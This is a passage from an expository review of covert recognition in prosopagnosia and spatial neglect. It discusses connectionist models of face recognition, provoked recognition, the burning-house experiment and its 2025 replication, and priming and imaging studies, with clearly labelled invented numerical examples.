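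This example uses invented numbers and a much simpler calculation than the real model. Suppose Paul McCartney's face raises its face unit to 0.8, and the threshold for familiarity is 0.6. If the link between the face unit and McCartney's identity unit is intact, the identity unit also reaches 0.8, and the face is familiar. If the injury halves the strength of the link, the identity unit reaches only 0.4, and the face is not familiar.

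The identity unit still passes on some of its activation. Suppose activation halves at each further link. The unit for "member of the Beatles" then reaches 0.2, and Ringo Starr's identity unit reaches 0.1. If the name "Ringo Starr" then appears and adds 0.1 to his identity unit at each step, the unit reaches 0.6 in five steps instead of six.

| Before the name "Ringo Starr" | McCartney's identity unit | McCartney's face familiar? | Starr's identity unit | Steps until the name is familiar |
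|---|---|---|---|---|
| No face | 0 | – | 0 | 6 |
| McCartney's face, weakened link | 0.4 | No | 0.1 | 5 |
| McCartney's face, intact link | 0.8 | Yes | 0.2 | 4 |

In the middle row, a face that is not recognised speeds up the response to a related name. The same weak activation can slow the response when the face and the name belong to different occupations, because the units for the two occupations inhibit each other. Burton and colleagues reproduced PH's results on both kinds of task by changing this one set of links.

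They discuss two other patients. MS has prosopagnosia but no covert recognition. ME does not have prosopagnosia, but she cannot retrieve facts about people she finds familiar. Damage to the links between identity units and facts would produce her pattern, since the identity units could still pass the threshold.

The threshold is the weakest part of the model. It resembles the response criterion of signal detection theory, except that it also limits forced choices, because the decision process has no access to activation below the threshold. According to Stone and Valentine, Burton and Young regard this as a defining feature of the model, although the level of the threshold is arbitrary.

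This restriction explains why PH scored 51%, but it does not allow for the slight ability that Stone and Valentine suspect in patients like him. Removing it would make the model too accurate. In the example, the identity unit for the familiar face would be at 0.4 and the stranger would have none, so the model would get nearly every pair right unless something else added a lot of random variation.

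### Damage to the visual units

*Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property* (Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera, 1993) places the damage earlier, in the visual processing of the face. Its network has one group of units for the appearance of faces, one for knowledge about people and one for names. Hidden units connect these groups. They are called hidden because they neither receive input from outside the network nor send output outside it.

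In this network, a pattern of activity across many visual units represents Paul McCartney's face, and other patterns represent his name and the facts about him. Each unit takes part in the patterns for many people, so no single unit stands for him. The strength of each connection, called its weight, determines how far activity in one unit raises or lowers activity in another.

During training, the network receives one person's pattern at a time, and a learning procedure adjusts the weights. After enough training, a face pattern on the visual units produces that person's patterns on the knowledge and name units, and a name pattern produces the matching face and knowledge patterns. This takes time, because the units keep influencing one another until the network settles into a stable pattern.

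Farah and colleagues then damaged the visual units to different degrees. They tested overt recognition by presenting a face and checking whether the network produced the right name or occupation. With enough damage its answers were poor, and in some cases no better than chance. At such levels of damage, they ran simulated versions of the three behavioural tests:

- **Learning names.** They retrained the damaged network on face-name pairs. It learned the pairs it had known before the damage faster than new combinations of the same kind.
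- **Matching faces.** They measured how long the visual units took to settle after a face appeared, as a stand-in for the time a person needs to analyse a face. Familiar faces settled faster than unfamiliar ones.
- **Classifying names.** They presented a name together with a face and measured how long the network took to produce the occupation. The face affected the time even though the network could not reliably classify that face on its own.

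These effects occur because the weights that remain after damage still contain some information about who is who, even when they are too few to produce the right answer. Training set them to work with those faces and names, whereas an untrained network's weights are random.

A second invented example shows why this helps with learning. Suppose that after the damage a face raises its correct name to an activation of 0.3 but a wrong name to 0.4, because the two people's patterns share many of the surviving units. The network therefore gives the wrong name. Suppose also that each training trial closes one fifth of the gap between a name's activation and the maximum of 1, and that the network has learned a name once its activation passes 0.8. The correct name passes 0.8 after 6 trials, while a new name that starts from 0 needs 8. The network learns the true pair faster, although before retraining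 it would have failed even a forced choice between the correct name and the wrong one.

Farah describes similar evidence from people without brain damage. She and Wallace taught volunteers a set of face-name pairs and waited six months for them to forget. When the volunteers learned pairs again, they were faster with those they had once known. Ordinary forgetting presumably weakens a memory without cutting it off from awareness, so faster relearning does not require an intact memory. But as Farah acknowledges, forgetting probably weakens a memory differently than brain damage does.

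### Objections to the network

Burton's group did not accept Farah's model. In *Simulating face recognition*, Young and Burton (1999) compared the two networks on results that neither was designed to explain. They concluded that Farah's network could simulate only the data it was built to simulate, whereas their own usually did well on the new tests. O'Reilly and Farah published simulations of several more covert tasks in the same year, using the same basic network. Burton and Young replied in *Simulation and explanation* (1999) that the two groups still disagreed about what a model of face recognition needs to explain. Neither group's verdict is conclusive, because each was assessing its own model against a rival's.

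Stone and Valentine, who built neither model, found that in the published simulations the difference in settling time between familiar and unfamiliar faces disappeared at levels of damage where the other two covert effects remained. PH showed all three effects, so a single level of damage may not reproduce everything he could do.

If damage to the visual units causes prosopagnosia, as Farah's account holds, the brain should also respond late to familiar faces, because activity would build up more slowly in the parts of the network that register familiarity. FE's response to familiar faces was not delayed. Bobes and colleagues also recorded a large N170 in FE, a negative voltage that appears about 170 milliseconds after a face is shown and reflects early analysis of the face, before the brain has compared it with familiar ones.

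FE's results make Farah's account less plausible in his case, but Stone and Valentine give reasons for caution. In a related experiment, his N170 was larger than the comparison group's, so his early processing of faces may not have been entirely normal. An earlier study by Bobes's group had also concluded that his stored memories of faces were impaired.

The case of another patient, HJA, suggests that the location of the damage matters. Young, Humphreys and colleagues, in *Recognition impairments and face imagery*, describe him as unable to combine the features of a face into a coherent whole. He showed no covert recognition, whereas PH showed a great deal, and some researchers infer that PH's damage affected a later stage. Farah could reply that HJA's visual damage was simply more severe. In her account, covert recognition occurs without overt recognition only within a certain range of damage,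 and more severe damage eliminates the covert effects too. This reply is reasonable, but it could explain any patient without covert recognition unless researchers can measure the severity of the damage independently.

### Provoked recognition

In some patients, experimenters have briefly induced conscious recognition of faces. Sergent and Poncet reported the first case in 1990, and Pitcher and colleagues summarise it. They showed PV, a patient with severe prosopagnosia, eight faces together, and she could not name any of them. They then told her that all eight people had the same profession, but not which one. PV replied that they were politicians, named seven of them and gave correct biographical details for the eighth. She said these were the first faces she had recognised in 15 years.

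Sergent and Poncet repeated the procedure with three other professions. PV named all eight actors, but none of the singers or television personalities. When they then showed her the faces from all four groups one at a time, she recognised none of them, not even the 15 she had just named.

Three more patients, including PH, recognised faces in groups after failing with single photographs. Shortly after seeing a group, PH could still name the faces individually, but two months later he could not name any.

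These results, like Herschel's recognition of Paul McCartney from several photographs together, are hard to explain if the patients' face recognition was intact but cut off from awareness. But if the face system or its connection to awareness is only weakened, several weak sources of activation can add up.

In the invented example with the Beatles, one face raised its identity unit to 0.4 and the unit for the shared fact to 0.2. Suppose the patient sees eight politicians. All eight identity units contribute to the unit for "politician", which rises to its maximum of 1. If half of that returns to each identity unit, the units for the eight people shown reach 0.9, above the threshold of 0.6. The units for politicians who are not shown reach only 0.5 and remain below it. When the patient sees a single face, its identity unit gets back only 0.1, which brings it to 0.5, so the face remains unfamiliar.

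This example doesn't explain why PV recognised nobody until Sergent and Poncet told her that the faces had something in common, since the activation in it would add up without a hint. The hint may have led her to search for a profession that fitted several faces at once. The example also doesn't explain why the method worked for politicians and actors but failed completely for singers. Burton and Young list provoked recognition among the questions on which they and Farah's group still disagreed.

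In Herschel's case, the photographs in each group all showed the same person. He had two strokes in 2008, and Pitcher and colleagues tested him 14 years later. In the first session he saw six photographs of each of ten famous people (only five of Paul McCartney, because of a computer error), mixed with photographs of strangers. Each appeared alone for three seconds. He recognised four of the famous people from at least one photograph and the other six from none. The experimenters then showed all six photographs of each person together, replacing any he had already recognised. He identified the same four people and three of the six he had missed: King Charles, McCartney and the politician Priti Patel.

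Guessing does not explain this, because Herschel never claimed to recognise a stranger, alone or in a group. He also did not seem to need the hint that all six photographs in a group showed the same person. For every group, the experimenter first asked whether Herschel recognised anyone, then gave the hint and asked who it was. In the first session, he began to answer after about six seconds on average for the seven groups he identified. That included the time taken to ask the first question, so he had probably recognised most of the people before he heard the hint.

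Pitcher and colleagues suggest that each photograph activates the same face recognition unit in a slightly different way. One might show a characteristic expression and another a familiar hairstyle, and together they could activate the unit more strongly than any single photograph. Brain scans also suggest that Herschel's face system is weakened. The regions that respond to faces are identifiable, but they respond less than in other people his age.

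Showing six photographs together also gives an unstable system six more chances to recognise the person from just one of them. Herschel's recognition varied a great deal between sessions. He recognised five photographs of Margaret Thatcher in the first session, but only one of the same photographs five weeks later. When he saw the photographs as a group in the second session, he recognised one additional person, McCartney, whom he had not recognised from single photographs. When the experimenters then showed the single photographs again, he recognised one of McCartney. Having just seen the group may have helped him, or this may have been another chance success.

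Herschel's results are therefore weaker evidence than PV's. PV named 15 of 16 politicians and actors when she saw their faces in groups, but none when she saw them one at a time afterwards, and repeated chances cannot easily explain this. Her case counts strongly against a completely severed connection, but it does not show whether the weakness lies in the links between faces and people, as Burton and colleagues propose, or in the visual units, as Farah and colleagues do.

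### A dissociation without a module for awareness

Farah's damaged network fails direct tests of face recognition but shows effects of recognition on indirect ones. No part of the network represents awareness, so the damage cannot have disconnected recognition from awareness. The same results in a patient are therefore not enough to show that the brain has a separate system for awareness, or that the injury has disconnected it. An indirect test may need less information than a direct one. To name a face, the network has to produce one complete pattern of activity and suppress all the others, but a small shift toward the right pattern is enough to change how long it takes to classify a name.

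*Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain* (Farah, 1994) extends this criticism to the common assumption that a brain injury removes one component and leaves the others working as before. If a patient loses only the conscious recognition of faces, researchers who assume this infer that the injury removed the component responsible for it. But in a network whose parts constantly influence one another, damage to one part changes what the others do, so the lost ability need not have had its own component.

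None of this shows that PH's brain works like the network. Burton's model produces much the same results with different units and damage in a different place, and a brain with a real system for awareness could also produce them. The simulations show only that such a system is not necessary to produce these results.

The simulation also leaves out the patient's experience. It defines overt recognition as producing the right name or occupation, but when PH fails to recognise someone, he also says that the face does not feel familiar. Healthy people often know that they have seen a face before without being able to name it, so a failure to name a face does not imply that it feels unfamiliar. The network has no output that could be compared with PH's reports about familiarity. It can explain why someone would fail to name a face and still respond faster to a related name, but it cannot show that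 the face feels unfamiliar or explain why.

In both models, covert recognition comes from what remains of a weakened system, so patients with milder prosopagnosia should have more of it. Young and Ellis argued in 2000 that a patient with only moderate prosopagnosia and no covert recognition on any test would be a serious problem for both models. Stone and Valentine knew of no such case in 2003.

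## The burning house experiment

Some patients with spatial neglect say that two pictures are the same yet consistently prefer one of them. John Marshall and Peter Halligan reported the best-known case in 1988, in *Blindsight and insight in visuo-spatial neglect*. According to the summary by Jelsone-Swain, Smith and Baylis (2012) in *The Effect of Stimulus Duration and Motor Response in Hemispatial Neglect*, a woman with left neglect looked at two drawings of the same house, one of which had flames on its left side. She said they were identical, but when asked which house she would prefer to live in, she consistently chose the one that was not on fire.

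The question about where to live is both an indirect measure and a forced choice, so she could answer it without claiming to have seen anything on the left.

Many readers thought her choice showed that she had unconsciously understood what the flames meant. People avoid burning houses because they know what fire does. If this knowledge guided her choice, her brain must have identified the marks on the left as fire and used that to answer a question about where to live, without her noticing the fire. That would be more impressive than most of the evidence from prosopagnosia. A politician's face slowed PH's response to an actor's name but did not help him make a sensible decision.

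This reading fits the wider view of neglect in Jon Driver and Jason Mattingley's 1998 review, *Parietal neglect and visual awareness*. They concluded that the brain extensively processes stimuli that patients miss on the neglected side, and to some degree identifies the objects there. Priming experiments, in which a missed picture affects the response to a later one, also support that view.

However, a consistent choice between two drawings does not show that the patient understands either of them. A child who always picks the sweetened yoghurt can taste the difference but may know nothing about sugar. Similarly, something about the left side of the burning house might have made that drawing slightly less attractive to Marshall and Halligan's patient, whatever it depicted, and she would then have kept choosing the other one.

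More trials with the same pair would make it more certain that she distinguished the drawings, but they wouldn't show why she preferred one. If her preference had nothing to do with fire and could have gone either way, she had an even chance of preferring the house without flames and appearing to understand the danger. Other patients have preferred the house with flames.

### Patients who chose the burning house

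In *Break-Down of Perceptual Awareness in Unilateral Neglect*, Bisiach and Rusconi (1990) tested four patients with neglect on pairs of drawings that differed on the left. The patients could not find the differences, but the differences sometimes influenced which drawing they preferred. *Different patterns of confabulation in left visuo-spatial neglect* (Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues, 2018) reports that one of the four kept choosing the burning house. This patient considered the house more "spacious" on the side with the fire, where the flames extended its outline.

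Bisiach and Rusconi also had their patients trace the outlines with a fingertip. The finger had to cross the altered detail or follow its edge, but in most cases the patient still could not find the difference. A failure to explore the left side of the page therefore cannot fully explain what these patients missed.

Dalla Barba and colleagues describe a more extreme case. PC, a 70-year-old businessman, had left neglect after a stroke in the right temporal and parietal lobes. Over five days, the researchers showed him the two houses 60 times, one above the other, with the burning house on top in half the trials. He chose to live in the burning house every time. He never noticed the flames, whereas ten healthy people of similar age and education all did.

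PC gave a reason in 50 of the 60 trials. In 37 of those 50, he said the house had a pergola, grapes or a little plant. In others he said it was cleaner or "more linear", and once that the people there cooked better food. The examiner sometimes pointed at the flames and asked whether they could be fire. PC replied that they couldn't, because fire goes up. When the examiner insisted that these flames did go up, he said fire should come out of the fireplace and the window above, although the drawing had no window there.

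PC's preference for the burning house was extremely consistent, and the flames were the only difference between the drawings. But if he had unconsciously understood that the house was on fire, he should have chosen the other one. His answers suggest that his brain registered a shape on the side of the house and interpreted it as a climbing plant, which would make his choice reasonable, since many people would like a vine on their house.

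The important difference from the 1988 case is that PC said the two houses were different. He was aware of a difference but wrong about what it was. He came closer to the original result with two of the eight other pairs, each of which Dalla Barba and colleagues showed him five times. One pair was two banknotes, one with its left part missing. PC always said they were the same and always chose the whole one. The other pair was two cows, one also missing its left part. He said they were the same four times and chose the complete cow each time.

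PC chose the complete item in all nine of those trials. The probability of this from independent guesses is 1 in 512. He may have preferred the whole banknote because half a banknote is worth less, or because any picture with a piece missing looks unfinished.

PC had said that the cows were the same, yet one of his reasons for choosing the complete cow was that it had "a different profile". A patient who answers "the same" may therefore have noticed more than the answer implies.

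A conservative response criterion could explain such answers. Someone with a weak impression that one house looks odd may still say the houses are the same, yet use that impression to choose which house to live in. Marshall and Halligan's patient could therefore have given both answers while slightly aware of the left side of the drawing.

A forced choice with a direct question would help test this explanation. The experimenter could tell the patient that one of the houses is on fire and ask her to guess which. If she guessed at chance but still chose to live in the house that was not burning, a high criterion could not explain the difference.

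### The reasons patients give

Some researchers have looked for signs of understanding in what patients say about their choices. Manning and Kartsounis (1993) tested a man with left neglect who chose the house without flames. According to Dalla Barba and colleagues, he explained that it had an extra fireplace. Neurologists call an invented explanation like this a confabulation when the patient doesn't intend to deceive. Manning and Kartsounis suggest that confabulations on this test reflect how much preconscious awareness a patient has of the left side.

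The fireplace is suggestive because it has to do with fire, but the man attributed it to the wrong house, and someone inventing an advantage for a house might well think of a fireplace anyway. Other patients' explanations have even less to do with fire. Dalla Barba and colleagues summarise a 1997 study by Doricchi and others of 13 patients with neglect. Some of those who chose the house without flames said they had no particular reason, since the houses were the same. Others called their choice "better" or "bigger", or said that it "works better". "Bigger" is an odd description of the house without flames if flames extend the outline of the other one, as they did for Bisiach and Rusconi's patient.

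The patient may also make up the reason only after choosing. Bartolomeo, de Vito and Seidel Malkinson (2017), in *Space-related confabulations after right hemisphere damage*, propose that confabulations like these are partly the left hemisphere's attempts to make sense of faulty information from the damaged right one. They build on a 1965 suggestion by the neurologist Norman Geschwind that the injury leaves the brain's speech area with incomplete messages about the left side of space, or none, and that the patient fills the gap with something plausible.

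If this is right, a patient's explanation is weak evidence about what caused the choice. An explanation that fits the picture, such as "spacious", may come from remaining information about the left side, while one that doesn't fit may be pure invention. PC's explanations need extra caution because he also confabulated in memory tests. While he was in hospital, examiners asked when he would next travel or go on holiday, and he answered "Next Tuesday". Still, he mentioned a plant in about three quarters of his explanations of the burning house, which would be surprisingly repetitive if he had no information about the shape on the left.

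### The 2025 repetition

All of these results come from single patients or small groups, and researchers are more likely to write up a patient who does something striking. One well-documented case can show that an effect is possible, but to find out how common it is, and whether it is related to neglect, researchers need to test many patients without choosing them for their results.

Moore, Hobden and colleagues (2025), in *Burning houses revisited*, did this with 54 stroke survivors, 21 of whom had neglect. They did not select patients by the location of the damage. They preregistered their planned analyses, putting them on record in advance so that they could not adjust them afterwards to produce a better result. Mattingley, who co-wrote the 1998 review, was one of the researchers.

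The patients did a longer, computerised version of the task. They said whether two pictures were the same or different, then indicated which they preferred. In the most important trials, one picture was intact and the other had fire or shading added on one side.

One patient, who did not have neglect, met the planned criteria by reliably preferring the intact pictures while reporting that the two versions were identical. Moore and colleagues then relaxed the criteria and found five more patients with the same pattern, only one of whom showed signs of neglect. They concluded that the preference is neither common in neglect nor exclusive to it.

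The numbers support this conclusion but don't rule out a moderate effect. Under the relaxed criteria, the pattern appeared in 1 of the 21 patients with neglect (5%) and in 5 of the other 33 (15%). That difference could easily be due to chance, so the study does not show that neglect makes the pattern less likely. With only 21 patients, the true rate in neglect could be as high as about 24%. But if unconscious understanding of neglected pictures were typical of the disorder, far more than one patient should have shown the pattern.

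The five additional patients are weaker evidence than the first, because Moore and colleagues found them in an exploratory analysis after changing the criteria. Testing many people also makes a lucky run of choices more likely. For example, if one guesser in 20 would meet a criterion by luck, two or three in a group of 54 would meet it. The risk is smaller here because a patient also had to report that the pictures were identical, and people who notice the fire will not say that.

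If the pattern is real in patients without neglect, it needs an explanation that does not depend on neglect. People who attend normally to both sides can also overlook a detail, especially after a stroke, and a detail they overlooked or barely noticed may still make a picture less appealing.

Jelsone-Swain and colleagues had earlier failed to confirm another single-case finding in neglect. One patient, searching for a target on a screen, had said "no" faster when he or she missed a target on the neglected side than when there was no target. The researchers who tested this patient called the response a "fast denial" and inferred that the brain had detected the missed targets. Jelsone-Swain and colleagues looked for the same effect in 12 patients with neglect, who had to report whether an X had appeared. The patients responded no differently to an X they had missed than to a screen without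 one. However, each version of the task had results from only five patients with neglect, so the study could have missed a small effect.

### What the shading control tests

Adding fire to a drawing of a house changes both its meaning and its appearance. The burning house has extra marks on one side, which make it less symmetrical and more cluttered. In the 1988 experiment, meaning and appearance always changed together, so the patient's choice could have depended on either.

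Moore and colleagues used shading to separate the two explanations. A shaded picture also has something added on one side, but it shows no fire. If patients avoid the burning picture because their brains have registered the danger, they should prefer the intact picture much more strongly over the burning one than over the shaded one. If they dislike any addition that spoils the picture, the two preferences should be about equally strong.

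All six patients showed similar preferences in the two conditions. Moore and colleagues therefore suggest that the preference did not come from unconsciously processing the meaning of fire. The simplest explanation is that the patients preferred a clean picture to one with something added.

This is good evidence against the usual interpretation, but it does not rule it out. Shading could make a house look dirty or damaged, and the patients might then have avoided the two kinds of picture for different reasons. A comparison within six patients could also miss a small additional effect of fire. Results from other people cannot show what Marshall and Halligan's patient understood in 1988, although her choices are no longer good evidence that she understood the fire.

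An experimenter could test for an understanding of fire more directly by also asking which house is hotter. Someone who has unconsciously recognised the flames should avoid the burning house when choosing where to live, but pick it as the hotter one. Someone who avoided it only because they dislike cluttered drawings would have no reason to switch.

A few patients do seem to prefer one of two pictures that they judge to be identical. Their brains must have information about the detail that distinguishes the pictures, and this information affects a deliberate choice. If "the same" was an accurate report of what the patient noticed, that is enough for implicit knowledge in the minimal sense, though it is much less than knowing that a house is on fire.

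## Other effects of stimuli on the neglected side

Researchers have reported several other signs of unconscious perception in neglect and extinction besides the burning house case. In most of them, the patient fails one test of what is on his left but passes another. If the test he passes requires less information than the one he fails, poor eyesight on the left could explain both results.

### Matching without naming

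Volpe, LeDoux and Gazzaniga (1979), in *Information processing of visual stimuli in an "extinguished" field*, showed two stimuli at once, one on each side, to four patients with extinction and parietal tumours. The patients could say accurately whether the two were the same or different, even when they could not name the one on the affected side. At times they denied that anything had been there.

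In *Unconscious perception of "extinguished" visual stimuli* (1991), Martha Farah, Monheit and Wallace replied that judging whether two objects match takes less information than naming them. Someone who sees only that the object on the left is long and thin can tell that it is not the apple on the right, but not whether it is a comb or a pen.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the pictures show eight objects, four long and four round, and the patient can make out only whether the left one is long or round. If he guesses among the four objects of that shape, he names 25% correctly. In the matching test, half of the pairs are identical, and he says "different" whenever one object is long and the other round, and "same" otherwise. He is right about all the identical pairs and about four sevenths of the others, or 79% overall, using only information he is aware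 of.

Farah and her colleagues tested this idea by degrading healthy people's view of one side of the display. These people could also match pictures they could not name. The researchers then made the identification test easier for patients with extinction by letting them choose between two alternatives for the stimulus on the left. The patients now did about as well at identifying as at matching. The invented patient would too. He would be right 79% of the time if he had to choose between the object on the left and one picked at random from the other seven.

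In *Levels of processing for visual stimuli in an "extinguished" field*, Berti, Allport and colleagues (1992) tested EM, a woman whose surgeons had removed part of her right temporal lobe to stop her seizures. She judged whether two photographed objects had the same name. She often could not name the left one, but she did better than chance even when the photographs showed one object from two viewpoints, or two different-looking objects of the same kind. She could not have done this just by comparing outlines, so her brain had some information about what kind of object was on the left, though perhaps too little to produce a name.

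*Comparison of cross-field matching and forced-choice identification in hemispatial neglect* (Verfaellie, Milberg and colleagues, 1995) used a two-alternative identification test like Farah's. As a group, the patients with neglect scored at chance on this test but above chance at matching. This is better evidence than the 1979 experiment provided, because the two tests required more similar amounts of information. However, the difference appeared only in the patients who identified pictures at chance. The others did equally well on both tests, as Farah would expect.

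The tests still differed in which pictures the patient had to compare. In the matching test, he compared two pictures that were both off to the side. To identify the left picture, he had to compare it with two new ones in the centre, which may be harder for someone with impaired attention. In a later paper, several of the same researchers acknowledged that small differences in timing and position could affect the results.

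### Priming and reaction times

A picture on the left may also speed up a patient's response to something related in the centre. *Seeing without a Scene* reports that a picture of a baseball flashed on the left helps patients recognise a picture of a baseball bat straight ahead, even if they did not see the ball. Psychologists call this semantic priming because it depends on meaning.

In 1993, Làdavas, Paladini and Cubelli reported semantic priming in a patient with left neglect, and McGlinchey-Berroth and colleagues found it in a group of patients who had to decide whether strings of letters were real words. If a picture of a ball on the neglected side primes the word "bat", the effect seems to require at least a rough identification of the ball, because a ball and a bat look quite different.

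Priming is better evidence of an unconscious effect when the interval between the two stimuli is short. With a longer interval, people can deliberately anticipate a related word, but only if they noticed the first stimulus. Psychologists usually consider priming automatic if the second stimulus starts less than about 300 milliseconds after the first, though some put the limit at 200 or 150 (Müller and Salles, 2013, *Studies on semantic priming effects in right hemisphere stroke*).

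Researchers also have to show that the patients were unaware of the pictures on the left. McGlinchey-Berroth and colleagues tested this with a forced choice, in which patients had to pick the picture they had just been shown, rather than relying on what the patients said they saw. Phillips estimates from the published scores that the patients' sensitivity (d′) was between 0.7 and 1.0. In a simple two-alternative forced choice, someone with that sensitivity would be right 69% to 76% of the time. The patients may therefore have had enough conscious information about some of the pictures to produce the priming.

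Phillips knows of no priming study in neglect that convincingly rules this out. Ruling it out would be hard, because a score at chance does not prove zero sensitivity. A patient who gets 50 out of 100 forced choices right could have a true success rate of up to about 60%, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.36. Patients with neglect also tire and lose concentration, which can lower their scores on a long test of awareness.

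Simpler reaction-time experiments give mixed results. *Parallel Interhemispheric Processing in Hemineglect* reports that patients with neglect reacted faster to two stimuli, one on each side, than to one, but patients who were blind on one side did not. The faster reaction requires only that the brain detect something on the left, and it does not show that the patients were unaware of it.

Jelsone-Swain and colleagues looked for "fast denials" and found no effect of missed targets. Their two experiments produced 20 sets of reaction times, with some patients contributing more than one. In 11 of the sets, the patient was on average faster to say "no" after missing an X than when there was no X on the screen, and in the other 9 the patient was slower. The researchers suggest that their task may not have engaged the patients' attention in the way needed to produce an unconscious effect. Since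 the patients only had to detect an X, the result does not contradict studies of priming by meaningful pictures, but it does show that missed stimuli do not always have an effect.

Other experiments compare how often patients miss different kinds of stimuli, which does not require proving that a patient was unaware of any of them. *Seeing without a Scene* reports that patients with extinction miss fewer meaningful stimuli than meaningless ones. Rappaport, Riddoch and colleagues, in *Unconscious Familiarity-based Color-Form Binding*, found that these patients miss objects less often when they are shown in their usual colours. The brain must therefore register something about a stimulus before it is settled whether the patient will report it. But a faint conscious impression of a familiar object may be easier to report than an equally faint impression of a meaningless shape.

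### Illusions produced by neglected features

Features that patients do not report can also change how they see the rest of a figure. In *Perception of geometric illusions in hemispatial neglect*, Ro and Rafal (1996) studied SD, a 59-year-old woman, six weeks after a large stroke in the right temporal and parietal lobes. She could see a single object on her left, so she was not blind there.

SD had to mark the middle of horizontal lines. People with left neglect usually put the mark too far to the right. To check that SD was not just reluctant to move her hand left, Ro and Rafal showed her lines that were already marked in the middle and asked her to point to the end nearer the mark. She chose the left end 15 times out of 16, so the left half evidently looked shorter to her.

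The lines in the main experiment had V-shaped fins at both ends, which either opened outwards beyond the line or folded back over it. When both fins open outwards, the line looks longer, which is the Müller-Lyer illusion. When only one does, the middle seems to shift towards that end, which is the Judd illusion. The table gives SD's average error over ten trials with each figure, measured as the length of the line to the left of her mark minus the length to the right.

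| Left fin (neglected) | Right fin | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Inwards | Inwards | 9 mm |
| Outwards | Inwards | 2 mm |
| Inwards | Outwards | 25 mm |
| Outwards | Outwards | 20 mm |

Turning the left fin outwards reduced the error by 7 mm when the right fin pointed inwards and by 5 mm when it pointed outwards. Both differences were statistically significant and in the direction the Judd illusion predicts, so SD's brain had registered which way the left fin pointed.

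Ro and Rafal also concluded that the neglected fins were as effective as the ones she saw. The raw scores suggest otherwise, since turning the right fin outwards changed the error by 16 or 18 mm. They reached their conclusion after allowing for the larger errors that patients with neglect make on lines that look longer. To estimate how much of the error was due to apparent length, they used the figure with two outward fins and assumed that the fins' pulls on the middle cancelled out. But the pulls cancel only if they are equally strong, which the calculation was supposed to show. If the effects of the fins add together, the method will give equal pulls whatever the patient's scores are. It is therefore unclear how strong the effect of the neglected fins was compared with that of the others.

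To find out whether SD was aware of the left fins, Ro and Rafal showed her pairs of these figures and asked whether they were the same or different. She said "same" for 23 of the 24 identical pairs and noticed 11 of the 12 differences on the right, but none of the 12 on the left.

Ro and Rafal chose this test partly because Volpe and his colleagues had found in 1979 that same-different judgements can reveal information that patients cannot put into words. Volpe's group took successful matching as evidence that patients had processed the left stimulus, whereas Ro and Rafal, in 1996, took SD's failure to match as evidence that she was unaware of it. If patients can match stimuli without being aware of them, SD's failure is surprising, because her brain evidently had some information about the fins.

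According to Phillips, SD might have been aware of the left fin when she marked the middle of the line but not when she compared two figures, or she might have been aware of it both times but unable to make the comparison. The comparison was harder because she had to sustain her attention and remember details of two figures instead of looking at one, and patients with neglect often have trouble with sustained attention and short-term memory. Phillips cites a 2001 study by Olk and colleagues, who found that the demands of the task do affect reported awareness in experiments like this one.

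People also tend to answer "same" when a difference is hard to see. Francis and Irwin (1995) warn that the proportion of correct answers in a same-different test depends on this kind of bias. SD's score on the left is therefore poor evidence that she was unaware of the fins. With only 12 trials, she could have missed every difference by chance even if she would notice up to a quarter of them in the long run.

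Phillips also discusses a 1998 experiment in which Vuilleumier and Landis used the Kanizsa figure, which consists of four black discs, each with a quarter cut out so that the cut edges line up. Healthy people seem to see a rectangle lying over the discs. Three patients with neglect marked the middle of this figure as they would for a real rectangle, which suggests that the two discs on the left contributed to the illusion.

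In a same-different test, these patients noticed all 24 differences on the right but only 4 of 24 on the left. They never said "different" when the figures were identical, so they probably weren't guessing on those four and probably had some awareness of the left side. Phillips also points out that the figures in this test differed in whether the discs were solid black or striped, whereas the illusion depends on the discs' cut edges, which did not change. A patient could consciously see the edges but fail to notice the stripes.

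Phillips suggests giving the same-different test to healthy people with the left side of the figure degraded, much as Farah did for matching and naming. If they also missed the differences but still showed the illusion, the patients' results could be explained without unconscious perception.

### Brain activity in response to missed stimuli

Brain scans can show, without a second behavioural test, how far the brain processes a missed stimulus. Rees, Wojciulik and colleagues (2000), in *Unconscious activation of visual cortex in the damaged right hemisphere*, scanned GK, the man with parietal damage whose fusiform face area responded to faces he did not report. They compared trials on which he missed the left picture with trials that had a picture only on the right. He gave the same answer on both, so any difference in brain activity must have been due to the left picture.

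The missed pictures activated the primary visual cortex and nearby areas of GK's damaged hemisphere. The activity had much the same location and time course as the response to a picture he saw on the left. The evidence that his brain distinguished faces from houses was weaker, because the responses to them differed only at a lenient statistical threshold. In a second study of GK, Rees and colleagues found a much clearer response to missed faces in the fusiform face area.

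*Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging and Evoked Potential Correlates of Conscious and Unconscious Vision* (Driver, Vuilleumier and colleagues, 2001) reviews both studies and one of another patient, CW. By the time of the second study, GK had partly recovered and missed only 28% of left pictures when there was also one on the right. CW missed 68% of left faces in the same situation, so researchers could compare seen and missed pictures within each patient. Visual areas, and parts of the parietal and frontal lobes in the undamaged hemisphere, were more active when the patients saw the left picture than when they missed it.

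Driver and colleagues conclude that activity in the visual areas is not enough for awareness when the parietal cortex is damaged. They suggest that a person may become aware of a stimulus only if these areas also interact with the parietal and frontal lobes. But the activity was weaker on trials when the patients missed the picture, so it may have been too weak to produce awareness.

Signal detection theory predicts a difference like this even if the patient is faintly aware of every picture. If researchers sort the trials by what the patient reported, the average response will be weaker for the missed pictures, because those are the trials on which the response fell below his criterion. The extra frontal and parietal activity could also be related to deciding on a different answer.

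Electrical recordings from the scalp show that the difference starts early. The first two voltage changes that normally follow a visual stimulus were reduced over GK's damaged hemisphere when he reported both pictures, and seemed to be absent when he missed the left one. Marzi and colleagues found reduced early responses to missed lights in another patient. These results favor Farah's view that patients perceive the left stimulus poorly, and count against the idea that the brain processes a missed stimulus normally until a final step to awareness fails. Driver and colleagues point out, though, that a weakened signal can still reach the areas that respond to faces.

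### When awareness should prevent an error

Esterman, McGlinchey-Berroth and colleagues (2002), in *Aware and unaware perception in hemispatial neglect*, used a method that the psychologist Larry Jacoby had developed to separate conscious from unconscious memory. Participants do two versions of the same task, and in one of them awareness and unconscious influence have opposite effects on the answer. The method does not require researchers to find two equally difficult tests.

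Esterman and colleagues tested ten patients with neglect and 14 healthy people of about the same age. They flashed a drawing of an object on one side and a meaningless jumble on the other for 200 milliseconds. After another 400 milliseconds, two letters appeared in the centre, and participants had to complete them to form the name of an object. In the inclusion version, they were supposed to use the name of the object in the drawing. In the exclusion version, they were supposed to name any other object.

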